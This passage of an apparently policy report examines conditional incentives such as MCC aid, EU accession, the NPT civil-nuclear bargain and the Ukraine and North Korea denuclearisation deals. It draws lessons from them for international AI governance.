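Gradual decline is harder to punish than a coup, because no single event forces a decision. In 2007 the MCC's chief executive said that countries whose scores had slipped were getting letters and help planning how to correct the problem. Öhler and colleagues conclude that the agency was strict about admitting countries, but that its threat to suspend them was probably no more credible than other donors' threats. They recommend automatic suspension.

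### When the provider breaks off

Until 2025, the main doubt about the MCC was whether it would punish recipients that failed to comply. Since then, recipients have also had to worry that they could lose the money even if they comply.

On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump froze most American foreign aid for a review. In March Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government was cancelling about 83 percent of the programmes of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the country's main aid agency since 1961. On 1 July the State Department took over what remained. Other large donors were cutting their budgets too, and Forster (2026), in *Donors promise new partnerships; their data says otherwise*, calls the fall in aid the steepest on record. Donors now also publish less about their plans, so recipients have less warning of further cuts.

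The MCC nearly closed as well. In April its staff were told that it would effectively shut down, according to the Center for Global Development's *The Impact of Shuttering the Millennium Challenge Corporation*, and about a third of them left. The agency survived, but in August its board ended seven compacts and five threshold programmes, some of them still in preparation. MCC's *Programmatic Updates* gives practical reasons, unrelated to the governments' conduct, for ending two of the largest. Lesotho's irrigation project probably could not be finished on time or within budget, and the cost of Malawi's roads had risen sharply. James Mazzarella of the Atlantic Council, quoted in Saldinger's *Weathering the storm* (2025), said the MCC had never before cancelled a compact with a country that was meeting its obligations.

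This unreliability leaves the recipient with less future benefit to lose by cheating, so the provider must offer more to sustain compliance. By a rough estimate from the earlier model's simplest case, the lowest sufficient offer rises from 12.2 to 17.8 if the recipient believes there is a one-in-five chance each year that the provider will end the programme whatever the recipient does.

But the MCC now has less to offer. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) requests $609 million, compared with $930 million in 2025. The MCC also says it has added an "America First lens" to its choice of countries and wants its digital projects to prepare the way for American AI technology. A government may therefore have to serve US commercial interests as well as pass the scorecard.

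Several recipients have kept trying anyway. Liberia's finance ministry has an office devoted to MCC eligibility, and allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026) describes a four-day retreat it held in October 2026 to agree national priorities. *Ghana Seeks a New US Grant Deal After Debt Default* (Ncube, 2026) reports that Ghana has begun talks on a third compact after losing access in 2025 because it had defaulted on its debts.

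Officials proposed in 2025 to end a group of compacts that included Zambia's, according to the Center for Global Development's *What Are They Thinking*. The compact survived, and in June 2026 Zambia agreed to move some of the money from farming to roads that serve a copper and cobalt export route, according to *Zambia and US Expand $491 Million Grant to Power Critical Minerals Future* (2026).

Other governments began to replace American money. In February 2025, for example, Nigeria's parliament added $200 million to the health budget. In new health agreements, the United States has since asked recipients to pay a larger share, though Think Global Health's *Tracking the "America First" Bilateral Health Agreements* finds gaps between these commitments and what countries need.

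Poor states still want the grants. It is harder to tell whether they will make difficult reforms in the hope of getting one, because the governance indicators lag behind events, and reforms already under way in 2025 may continue for other reasons.

### What the European Union offers and asks

EU membership is a much larger reward than a compact. It brings access to the single market, the right of citizens to live and work in other member states, and money for poorer regions. Öhler and colleagues point out that this money follows agreed rules, so the richer members cannot stop paying whenever their politics change. A new member also gets votes on EU law and a veto over some decisions, so membership counts as power sharing. A candidate can expect these benefits to outlast the governments that promised them.

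At a 1993 summit in Copenhagen, EU leaders set out what the former communist states of Central and Eastern Europe would have to do to join. A candidate needs stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and protection of minorities. It needs a working market economy that can withstand competition inside the Union. It must also be able to take on the obligations of membership, which include adopting all existing EU law.

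The European Commission, the EU's executive, reports on each candidate's progress, and the candidate negotiates EU law chapter by chapter. Candidates got some aid and trade access along the way, but membership came only at the end. Every existing member must agree to admit a candidate.

The political scientists Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier explained the results with their external incentives model, published in 2004. In this model, a government adopts EU rules if it values the reward more than what it would lose at home by adopting them. Adoption is more likely if the reward is large and comes soon, the condition is clear, and the government believes that it will be admitted if it complies and kept out if it doesn't. Adoption is less likely if the rules would make the government lose power or if other powerful groups can block them. The credibility of the offer and the losses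 at home explained most of the differences between countries.

In 2020, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier revisited the model and applied it to the later candidates in the Balkans and to states that had already joined. They argued that it still worked well, partly because it also explained failures. Governments had less reason to accept burdensome rules when membership was distant or doubtful, or had already been granted.

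### Slovakia before and after 1998

Slovakia applied to join the EU in 1995 under Vladimír Mečiar, a nationalist prime minister who was dismantling the checks on the government. In 1996, Mečiar's party expelled a deputy from parliament after he left the party, and the government ignored rulings of the constitutional court. It also restricted the use of minority languages, although about a tenth of the population was Hungarian.

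The EU sent Slovakia formal protests in 1994 and 1995, with little effect. In July 1997 the Commission judged that only Slovakia, among the ten Central and Eastern European applicants, failed the political conditions. That December EU leaders left it out of the first round of negotiations, which included Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic.

Mečiar still did not comply. The condition was clear enough, and the exclusion showed that the EU would enforce it. But complying would have meant giving up the methods that kept him in power, and no plausible amount of money would have made up for that.

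In September 1998, Mečiar's party came first in the election with 27 percent of the vote, but four opposition parties together won 93 of the 150 seats. Mikuláš Dzurinda formed a coalition that included the Hungarian minority's party, and parliament passed a law on minority languages the following summer. The EU opened membership negotiations with Slovakia in February 2000. Slovakia finished them in December 2002, at the same time as countries that had started almost two years earlier, and joined the EU along with nine other states in May 2004.

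The reward was the same for Mečiar and Dzurinda, so the difference in what each stood to lose at home by complying better explains the change. Schimmelfennig, Stefan Engert and Heiko Knobel reached a similar conclusion in 2003 by comparing Slovakia, Latvia and Turkey. The EU may also have helped to change the government. Its rejection gave the opposition proof that Mečiar was isolating the country, and gave four very different parties a common aim. But many Slovaks were also angry about corrupt privatisation and the abuse of power, and a large civic campaign had raised turnout, so it is hard to say whether Mečiar would have kept power without the EU's rejection.

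### Hungary and Poland after they joined

At first, joining the EU did not seem to undo the reforms. Öhler and colleagues cite a study that found no general pattern of reversal in anti-corruption policy in Latvia and Slovakia during their first three years as members. Another review found that reforms had lasted better than researchers had predicted. New laws had become routine by then, and European courts could enforce many of them.

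These studies came too early to cover the most serious reversals. After winning a two-thirds majority in 2010, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary wrote a new constitution, changed the electoral rules and put allies in charge of supposedly independent institutions. In Poland, the Law and Justice party took control of the constitutional court after 2015 and then of judicial appointments. Either country would probably have failed the political conditions if it had been applying for membership then.

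The EU had no power to expel Hungary or Poland. It could suspend a member's voting rights, but only after all the other members had agreed that there was a serious and persistent breach, and Hungary and Poland each promised to veto such a finding against the other. In effect, both countries had received the full reward of membership before showing that they would keep meeting the EU's standards.

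The EU then gave itself a way to withdraw part of the benefit. Under a regulation in force since 2021, a qualified majority of member governments can suspend EU money if a member's breaches of the rule of law put the budget at risk, so one ally of that member can no longer block the penalty. In December 2022 they froze about €6.3 billion for Hungary. According to Xinhua's *EU Commission proposes unlocking 4.2 billion euros in frozen funds for Hungary* (2026), this was 55 percent of the commitments under three regional funding programmes. The Commission also held back money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund until Hungary met separate conditions.

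Orbán's government passed some judicial reforms in 2023 to get part of the money. The Commission released about €10 billion of other frozen funds that December, the day before a summit at which Orbán could have vetoed the opening of membership talks with Ukraine. His veto power gave the other governments a reason to be lenient with Hungary. At the summit, Orbán left the room and let the decision pass. The Commission said the reforms had met its conditions, but the European Parliament sued it over the release.

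Hungary had to wait for a new government to unlock the rest of the money. Péter Magyar defeated Orbán in the April 2026 election after promising to recover the frozen funds, and he reached an agreement with the Commission in May. By 31 August, the deadline for meeting the recovery fund's conditions, parliament had passed more than 100 pieces of legislation. Xinhua's *Hungary meets conditions to unlock 10 bln euros in EU recovery funds* (2026) reports that the government said it had met every condition for about €10 billion.

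In October the member governments also lifted the 2022 measures and released €4.2 billion, as Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026) describes. The rest of the original €6.3 billion had lapsed because EU budget rules cancel money left unused for too long.

The freeze thus did little to change Orbán's conduct, but it gave the opposition a popular promise and the next government a strong reason to legislate quickly. Inflation, a weak economy and corruption scandals also hurt Orbán, so the frozen money probably contributed only modestly to his defeat.

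Poland got its money on easier terms. Law and Justice lost power in 2023, and Donald Tusk's new government presented a plan to restore judicial independence. In February 2024 the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion, although most of the necessary laws had not passed. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, then blocked important parts of the plan. Karol Nawrocki, who succeeded him in 2025, also had the party's support. The EU had relied on a promise from a friendly government that could not enact the laws on its own.

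### Why few providers can offer membership

A provider can make joining worth so much only if it has a very large market, has rules that will outlast its current government, and is willing to let newcomers vote on those rules. The United States has the market, but neither its aid programmes nor its trade agreements give other states a vote on American law. Proposals to reward safety commitments with membership of an AI coalition would face the same difficulty if members wanted a real say over the leading state's models.

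When members decide jointly, each existing member also has a chance to break the group's promise. North Macedonia changed its name in 2019 to settle a dispute with Greece, which had blocked its path to the EU for a decade. France blocked the opening of membership talks that October, and Bulgaria blocked it the following year over disputes about history and language. Talks formally began in 2022, but the EU made further progress depend on a constitutional amendment recognising the country's Bulgarian minority. In 2024 voters replaced the government that had made the earlier concessions with a party that refused to amend the constitution on those terms.

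## Civil nuclear technology in return for renouncing weapons

Since the 1950s, governments with nuclear technology have supplied reactors, fuel and training to states that promised to use them peacefully. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 turned this practice into a bargain open to every country. Nearly all states have joined, and only nine have nuclear weapons today. Civil help is part of the reason so few do, but alliances and American pressure probably mattered more, and in a few countries the help moved the government closer to building a bomb.

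The trade is awkward because civil and military programmes share some equipment. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise the share to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors, and the same machines can raise it to the roughly 90 percent that weapon designers prefer. Reactors also turn some of their uranium into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the used fuel. For this reason, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*, even enrichment and reprocessing plants that a government calls peaceful often cause alarm. A country that has a power reactor but neither kind of plant can generate electricity without having an easy route to a bomb.

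### From Eisenhower's fuel bank to the treaty

American law had kept nuclear technology secret since 1946, even from Britain, but by 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs. That December, Eisenhower (1953) told the United Nations General Assembly in his *Atoms for Peace Speech* that the knowledge would eventually reach other nations, possibly all of them. He proposed that governments with nuclear stockpiles give some of their uranium and fissionable material to an international agency. The agency would guard the material and allocate it to medicine, agriculture and electricity generation, leaving the great powers less for weapons.

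Eisenhower expected the first contributions to be small. He thought the plan's great virtue was that it could start without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of negotiating a worldwide inspection system. In the speech, he did not ask recipients to renounce nuclear weapons. The programme was partly meant to win friends, and *US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, from the Middle East Institute, NUS, describes it as a largely successful way of keeping developing countries out of the Soviet orbit.

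The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 with two conflicting tasks. According to Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower*, it had to promote peaceful nuclear power and discourage the spread of weapons. A planned international fuel bank hardly got going, because suppliers preferred bilateral deals in which they chose the customer. American and Soviet engineers were soon building research reactors around the world, often in return for little more than a written promise of peaceful use. The IAEA did open a small fuel bank in Kazakhstan in 2019, with 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for members whose normal supply fails.

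The NPT required much more of recipients. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested before 1967. Under Article II, every other member promises not to build or acquire nuclear weapons or seek help in making them. Under Article III, it accepts IAEA safeguards, meaning accounting and inspections, on all the nuclear material in its peaceful programme. According to UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, a state that joins late must start negotiating its safeguards agreement by the day it joins and have it in force within eighteen months.

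In return, Article IV confirms an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided that the state keeps its promise about weapons. Members also agree to allow "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those able to help must do so, taking into account the needs of developing areas. In Article VI, members promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

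The promise to renounce nuclear weapons is more precise than the promise to share civil nuclear technology. An inspector can establish whether a state has diverted plutonium, but nobody can say how many reactors the "fullest possible exchange" of technology requires. The treaty sets no sum of money and creates no fund. It also contains no promise to defend a member that gives up nuclear weapons and is then attacked, and any member can withdraw on three months' notice.

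For West Germany and Japan, which had strong nuclear industries, Article IV mattered mainly because it limited what they gave up. Both kept the right to enrich uranium and insisted on safeguards that would not handicap their companies. A poor country without engineers got much less out of the same right unless it had outside help.

### Technical cooperation and the complaint about money

The IAEA provides much of that help through its technical cooperation programme. A government proposes a project, and the agency supplies experts, training and equipment. Most of it has little to do with power stations. Projects have set up radiotherapy clinics, traced groundwater with isotopes and, in Zanzibar in the 1990s, wiped out the tsetse fly by releasing males sterilised by radiation.

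Member states pay for safeguards through compulsory dues, but contributions to the Technical Cooperation Fund are voluntary. In the early 2020s the fund's target was around €90 million a year for about 150 countries and territories, or about €600,000 each. By comparison, the four reactors that the United Arab Emirates ordered in 2009 cost about $20 billion. Developing countries have argued for decades that the money should be "sufficient, assured and predictable", and they object that suppliers have tightened export controls on technology that Article IV had seemed to promise them. The complaint about money is hard to dismiss, because the recipients' obligations are binding and permanent while each donor decides every year how much to contribute.

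The programme is also poorly suited to rewarding compliance. Any IAEA member qualifies, whether or not it has joined the NPT, and Pakistan has received many projects while building a nuclear arsenal outside the treaty. The US Government Accountability Office calculated in 2009 that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria had together received more than $55 million over eleven years. The IAEA can withhold help, and in 2007 it suspended about twenty projects in Iran after United Nations sanctions, but Iran's enrichment programme did not depend on those projects.

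### What the inspectors check

Safeguards work like a financial audit. The state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and reports every change. Inspectors compare the records with what they find, weighing items, taking samples and checking the seals and cameras they left behind. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a first bomb. It tries to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month. For low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing before it can be used in a bomb, the goal is a year.

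The method fails if a state builds a second, undeclared programme, as Iraq did before 1991. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, including those with no nuclear material to count, such as centrifuge workshops and uranium mines. Inspectors can also ask to visit sites that the state has not declared. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that campaigns for stricter controls, 144 states have brought such a protocol into force.

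The IAEA can't punish violations itself. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agency's board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, which may then impose sanctions or authorise force. In the earlier model, inspectors raise p, the chance of detecting a breach, while q, the chance of losing the benefit afterwards, depends on suppliers and on the five governments that can veto Security Council action.

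### The agreement with the United Arab Emirates

Supplier states can demand more than the treaty requires. Under section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, American companies can export reactors and fuel only to countries that have signed a cooperation agreement meeting nine conditions. Among other things, the country must get American consent before it enriches or reprocesses the material, and the United States may demand the exports back if the country tests a nuclear device or violates its safeguards.

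In 2009 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) went further by giving up enrichment and reprocessing on its territory. It was the first American partner to do so in an agreement of this type, according to the president's message in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009). The UAE also had to bring the Additional Protocol into force before the United States licensed any exports. If the UAE breaks the ban, the United States can stop cooperating, require the return of what it supplied and end the thirty-year agreement on 90 days' notice. The United States promised to "endeavor" to ensure a reliable supply of fuel.

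A supplier can more believably threaten to stop supplying fuel and parts than to take back a used reactor, and a cutoff would do more harm each year as the country came to depend on nuclear electricity. PBS's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn* recounts that the UAE built its Barakah plant with South Korean help. The Korean design contained American technology, so the plant still depended on good relations with the United States.

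It is less clear that the offer changed the UAE's policy. Its government had announced in 2008, before it had an American agreement, that it would buy fuel abroad instead of enriching its own, and the deal made this policy a legal duty. The UAE gave up little by complying, because it had no enrichment programme to close and a country with four reactors can buy fuel more cheaply than it can make it. The United States mostly gained assurance that a later government would not change course.

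### Saudi Arabia gets better terms

Saudi Arabia began in much the same position. In 2008 it signed a memorandum with the United States and said it meant to buy its fuel on the market. The United States then asked it to accept the UAE's terms, and Saudi Arabia consistently refused, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *US greenlights Saudi nuclear deal*. Saudi Arabia has uranium that it would like to enrich and export, though the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency judged in a joint report that the deposits were severely uneconomic to mine. It is also a rival of Iran, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, the kingdom would follow "as soon as possible".

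In July 2026, after more than a decade of talks, the United States and Saudi Arabia signed an agreement that dropped both of the main American demands. Saudi Arabia does not have to adopt the Additional Protocol, and it may be able to enrich uranium, initially to 5 percent and later to 20 percent, if studies support this and both governments agree. The first study will take two years. One option is a "black box" plant that Americans would build and run in the kingdom without letting Saudis near the centrifuges. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Saudi Arabia may pursue enrichment alone or with another partner after ten years if the study comes out against it. If so, the American refusal would only be temporary.

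A separate safeguards agreement covers the places where the two countries work together. Inspectors can enter these at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site. They have no right to visit undeclared sites or to take environmental samples over a wide area. The Arms Control Association listed these among other gaps in November 2026 when it urged senators to vote the deal down. The arrangement is therefore reasonably good at detecting diversion of American material but poor at finding a secret plant, which is the bigger worry in a country that has talked openly about matching Iran.

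Supporters argue that the United States had to make concessions or lose its influence to another supplier. Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies have been invited to bid for the first two Saudi reactors. J Street's *What to Know About the US Saudi Nuclear Agreement* (2026) cites Turkey and Egypt as a warning, saying they turned to Russia in the absence of an American agreement. The example is weak because both had agreements with the United States in force when they chose Russian reactors. Russia offered to finance and build the plants, which the American agreements did not do.

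States also have weaker alternatives to an American deal when they want enrichment technology than when they want reactors. Neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, and Russia's state nuclear company prefers to sell reactors with a lifetime of fuel. Russia and China both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 states that coordinate their export rules. Under the group's guidelines, members should export enrichment plants only to states that have an Additional Protocol or an approved alternative. The United States pushed for that rule and may now be weakening it. Winning contracts for American companies also appears to have been a major motive, though no American company has sold India a reactor since the US-India nuclear deal took effect in 2008.

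The concession to Saudi Arabia may weaken the United States' agreement with the UAE. That agreement, signed in 2009, promises the UAE terms at least as good as those the United States gives any other non-nuclear state in the Middle East. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) says the UAE can therefore revisit its own promise if the United States offers enrichment to a neighbour. A clause like this reassures the first state to sign, but a provider that later relaxes its demands for a state that bargains harder may have to relax them for everyone.

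The day after the signing was complete, President Trump added a further demand, writing that approval was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords and so recognising Israel. The agreement contains no such condition, and the administration sent it to Congress unchanged on 24 August. On 1 December, according to Zengerle's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026), the sponsors of a resolution to block the deal expected a Senate vote within days, but the resolution seemed unlikely to pass both chambers. Two days later, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicted that the agreement would take effect before the end of the month, but noted that the new Democratic Congress could make it hard to implement.

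### How India got the plutonium for its first test

The worst failure of civil nuclear help came from a deal that predated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a 40-megawatt (thermal) research reactor, later known as CIRUS, and the United States sold India the heavy water to run it. India promised both governments that it would use what they supplied for peaceful purposes, but neither insisted on inspections.

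A reactor of this kind makes about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces. A 40-megawatt reactor running 60 percent of the time makes nearly 9 kilograms a year. India built its own reprocessing plant nearby and began separating the plutonium in the mid-1960s. On 18 May 1974 it set off a device containing roughly 6 kilograms, less than a year's output.

India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied breaking any promise. The claim was more plausible in 1974 than it sounds now, because American and Soviet engineers had been studying the use of nuclear blasts to dig canals, and Article V of the NPT promised members a share of the benefits of such explosions. But India went ahead knowing how Canada, its supplier, read their agreement, because Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau had warned in 1971 that Canada would reconsider its cooperation if Canadian equipment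 contributed to an explosive device.

Canada suspended its help within days and ended it for good in 1976. That delayed India's power programme by years, but Canada could not take back the reactor, which ran until 2010, or what Indian engineers had learned. The United States reacted more mildly and kept sending fuel to a power station near Mumbai for several years. In response to the episode, the suppliers formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and over time most of them stopped selling to states that would not accept inspection of their whole programme.

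India had never joined the NPT, so it could not violate the treaty. Because it stayed outside, suppliers restricted nuclear trade with it for three decades. In 2008 the United States and the other suppliers made an exception that let India buy reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons. Governments that had given up the option of a bomb for the same benefits could reasonably ask what they had gained by doing so.

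### Does civil help lead to bombs?

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argued in 2009 that India was part of a pattern. He collected more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements that governments signed between 1950 and 2000. After allowing for differences in wealth, industry, alliances and rivalries, he found that states with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they also got into military disputes. About 80 percent of the states that ever began a weapons programme had first received civil help. The exceptions were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which all started before such help was available.

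The explanation is plausible because civil help trains physicists and engineers, which makes a weapons programme cheaper and lets its advocates promise quicker results. A government that felt safe when it ordered its first reactor may no longer feel safe after losing a war. Fuhrmann added in a 2012 book that suppliers mainly used the help to strengthen allies and to court their enemies' enemies. If so, their choice of recipients often had little to do with how well a state kept its nonproliferation promises.

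The 80 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because by the 1960s almost any country with a serious interest in nuclear science had signed a cooperation agreement, so any later weapons programme was bound to come after one. Most recipients never tried to build a bomb. Weapons programmes are also so rare that the risk of one can stay small even after a large relative increase. For example, if help raised the yearly chance of starting a programme from 0.1 to 0.5 percent (invented numbers), an average recipient would still be expected to go 200 years before starting one.

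Christoph Bluth and other critics replied in 2010 that a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a research reactor, so its ambition may lead to the agreement rather than result from it. One of the critics, Matthew Kroenig, thinks the kind of help matters most. Training radiologists and building a reprocessing plant both count as cooperation, but only the plant brings a state much closer to a bomb. In a 2009 study, Kroenig found that states were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received sensitive assistance, meaning weapon designs, weapons-grade material or help with enrichment and reprocessing plants.

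In 2014, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reached a related conclusion about the IAEA's own projects. States that had received technical cooperation related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. This is awkward for the agency because the projects were meant to be part of the reward for restraint. Again, it is hard to tell how far states asked for this help because they were already interested in weapons.

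A 2017 study by Nicholas Miller found that states with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons than states without them. Miller accepts that the programmes provide skills useful for weapons, but argues that they also attract foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons effort more likely to be noticed, and give the state something to lose if suppliers cut it off. Miller and Fuhrmann measured different things, and both may well be right. An agreement can bring in training and a research reactor without making the state dependent on the supplier, as in India, whereas a power station needs fuel for forty years.

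Taiwan makes a good comparison with India. Canada sold it a research reactor of nearly the same design, which started up in 1973, and Taiwan's scientists also worked on reprocessing. But Taiwan relied on the United States for weapons, protection against China and fuel for its power stations. Under American pressure it gave up its reprocessing work in the 1970s, and in 1988, after a senior scientist defected, it shut the reactor down.

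### What kept most states from building weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped to keep the number far lower. Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found in 2016 that states which had ratified it were less likely to pursue weapons, even after accounting for the fact that states without such ambitions were more likely to join. Their result covers the treaty as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from civil nuclear help.

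The help can't have been decisive for most members, because they had no realistic prospect of getting a bomb. They gave up very little, so a few projects and a statement of their rights were enough. Egypt was harder to persuade. It signed in 1968 but did not ratify until 1981, when it wanted reactors and American law had made full inspection a condition of supply. It concluded an agreement with the United States that same year. This is about the clearest case of civil help changing a government's decision, but Egypt fared badly in the deal, since no American reactor was ever built there.

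The states that could most easily have built weapons were mainly rich allies of the United States, protected by American troops or security guarantees. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found in 2014 that states with such guarantees were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The United States could also threaten to withdraw its protection. When South Korea ordered a reprocessing plant from France in 1975, American officials warned that this endangered both the finance for its next power reactor and the wider alliance. South Korea cancelled the order early in 1976. The reactor loan was a benefit the United States could revoke, and that may have helped, but a government facing North Korea would have worried much more about the alliance.

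The Soviet Union left its allies even less choice. It helped draft the treaty and expected them to sign it. It also generally took back the used fuel from the reactors it built in Eastern Europe. This was a good design because it gave allies electricity without letting them build up a stock of plutonium that could be used in weapons.

Sanctions seem to have worked best as a threat. In a 2014 study, Miller argued that after the United States passed laws in the 1970s threatening to cut off aid to states that imported enrichment or reprocessing technology, governments that depended on that aid mostly stopped trying to obtain the technology. The states that went ahead, such as Pakistan and North Korea, expected to manage without American help or to be forgiven. Civil nuclear help therefore looks like a useful addition to pressures that were already strong. There is much less evidence that it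 could have persuaded states to renounce weapons without those pressures, and states that had started building weapons usually asked for other things in return for giving them up.

### How far the nuclear bargain fits AI

Wasil and colleagues list benefit sharing among the lessons that AI negotiators could take from the IAEA, and Chips for Peace borrows from the nuclear model even in its name. The political parts of the bargain transfer fairly easily, since a provider of AI can also offer access, require inspections and reserve the right to end that access. The physical facts that made the nuclear bargain enforceable are harder to reproduce.

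Nuclear material is scarce, and inspectors can detect a theft by weighing what remains. If 8 kilograms of plutonium leave a store, the store holds 8 kilograms less. A model's weights are a file that a thief can copy without removing the original, so an inspector who finds the file in place has learned very little about whether it was stolen. Chips are more like uranium, because their number is limited and few companies can make them, but smugglers have apparently already moved hundreds of thousands into China.

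Large data centres are also fairly easy to find, since they use as much electricity as a town, but finding one doesn't reveal what it is being used for. The UAE could give up enrichment and keep reactors because the two need different buildings and equipment. In a data centre, the same chips can run a hospital's chatbot and later train a forbidden model, and the two uses may look much alike from outside the building.

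The hardest difference to overcome is that AI's benefits are less separable from its dangers than those of nuclear power. Fuel enriched to 5 percent can run a power station but can't cause a nuclear explosion. A capable general-purpose model that can repair the tax office's software can probably also find ways to break into someone else's, and there is no known way to supply only the first ability. Narrow models avoid this problem but make the offer less attractive. The nuclear bargain has the same problem with enrichment plants, which can make both reactor fuel and weapons material, and after seventy years suppliers still haven't agreed on a solution.

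Remote access to AI models is probably the closest equivalent to imported reactor fuel. The recipient gets the output without the facility that produces it. The provider can cut off access at once, whereas a loaded reactor will run for a year or more after the last fuel delivery. The recipient therefore has to trust the provider even more than the UAE has to trust its fuel suppliers, because it can't stockpile access.

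Any limit on computing power would also need regular revision. The IAEA's 8-kilogram figure for plutonium has lasted for decades because a bomb takes about as much plutonium as it did in 1974. But the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability keeps falling as training methods improve, so a threshold that covered every dangerous training run this year could miss some next year.

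## Paying states to give up weapons programmes: Ukraine, North Korea, Libya and Iran

Between 1994 and 2015, Ukraine, North Korea, Libya and Iran each agreed to give up nuclear weapons or accept limits on the means of making them. In return they got some mix of fuel, money, sanctions relief and promises about their security. All four did much of what they had agreed to, at least for a few years. But Russia later invaded Ukraine, North Korea built a bomb, and NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow the Libyan government. The United States withdrew from its deal with Iran and eventually bombed the country. Any government offered a similar deal today knows what happened in these four cases.

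### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, more than in any other country except Russia and the United States. Ukraine had custody of the weapons, but the launch codes stayed in Moscow. Ukrainian engineers might have bypassed the codes within a year or two, since some of the missiles were made in Ukrainian factories. Keeping the arsenal working would have been harder, because warheads need regular servicing and Ukraine had no plant that could service or replace them.

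Ukraine promised in 1992 to join the NPT without nuclear weapons, but many members of its parliament wanted compensation and protection first. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1993 that Ukraine should keep the weapons, because nobody else would reliably defend it against Russia. Steven Miller replied in the same issue that trying to keep them would make Ukraine less safe.

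In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that Ukraine would send every nuclear warhead to Russia for dismantling. In the first ten months, Ukraine would send at least 200, and Russia would send back fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for Ukrainian power stations. The United States advanced Russia $60 million towards the fuel and promised Ukraine at least $175 million to destroy missiles and silos. Russia also wrote off some of Ukraine's oil and gas debts.

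This part of the deal worked well. Ukraine sent warheads to Russia by train in batches while Russia sent fuel back, so neither side had to trust the other with much at once. Ukrainian observers could watch the dismantling in Russia. The last warheads left Ukraine by June 1996. The United States spent more than $500 million on dismantling in Ukraine.

In the *Memorandum on Security Assurances in Connection with Ukraine's Accession* (1994), signed in Budapest on 5 December, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's existing borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised to ask the UN Security Council to help if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. They agreed to consult if questions arose about these commitments, but did not promise to send troops or weapons.

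Ukraine wanted guarantees like those NATO members give each other, but American negotiators insisted on the weaker word "assurances". The French title in the UN treaty series uses *garanties*, and the Russian and Ukrainian versions also use their words for "guarantees".

In 2014 Russia seized Crimea and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine asked for the consultations it had been promised, but Russia did not attend. Russian officials said they had promised only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, although the memorandum they signed also contained other promises. In October 2014, almost twenty years after signing the memorandum, Ukraine registered it with the United Nations. This had little practical effect because Russia could veto any action by the Security Council. In February 2022 Russia invaded on a much larger scale. Britain and the United States then gave Ukraine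 far more help than they had promised in 1994, but did not join the fighting.

No one can know whether Russia would have attacked a nuclear-armed Ukraine. Trying to keep the warheads might have led to an attack, or at least crippling isolation, in the 1990s, when Ukraine badly needed foreign money. So the deal was probably reasonable for Ukraine at the time. It was weak because Ukraine gave up warheads it could not get back in exchange for promises that had to hold indefinitely. After 2014, and certainly after 2022, a government would be unwise to give up much for an assurance that carries no penalty for breaking it.

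### North Korea's frozen reactor

North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, after inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In spring 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon. The rods contained enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs, and the American government considered an air strike. Instead, the two countries signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994, ending what the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* calls an 18-month crisis.

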